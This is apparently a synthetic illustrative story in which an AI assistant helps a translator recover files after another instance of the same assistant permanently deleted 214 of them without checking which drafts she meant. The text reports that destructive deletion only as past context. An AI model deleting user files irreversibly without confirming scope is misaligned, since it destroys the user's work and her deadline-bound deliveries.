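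Nadia agrees. The log shows that the assistant permanently deleted 214 files at 4:12 p.m. on Monday, and her external drive has a backup from noon. "Another conversation with this assistant deleted the folder," the instance tells her. "You had asked it to clear out old drafts, and I can't find any sign that it checked which files you meant. Your backup has 209 of the 214. I can copy those to a USB stick. I'd rather not put them back on the laptop yet, because that could overwrite the other five, which a recovery program might still find. Shall I go ahead?"

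An assistant in a hurry to make amends might have restored the backup to the laptop immediately and destroyed the last five files.

Nadia says yes. The instance copies the files, checks that all 209 are there and opens a few to make sure they work. She then asks why the files were deleted and whether it will happen again. The instance answers: "I can't tell from the log why it happened. The instance that deleted them may have assumed that everything in the folder was a draft. If I'm running on the same model, I could make the same mistake, so I'll show you a list before I delete anything in this conversation. I can't make other conversations do that, but you can turn off permission to delete in the settings. The company that makes this app should know too, so I've drafted a report for its support form, with the times and the number of files but no client names. Do you want to check it before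 you send it?"

One of the five missing translations is due that afternoon, and Nadia asks the assistant to write to the client. It drafts a short email saying that the file will be late, and leaves her to decide whether to mention the AI. If she hadn't asked and the assistant had only found the client's address in the log, it should not have contacted the client.
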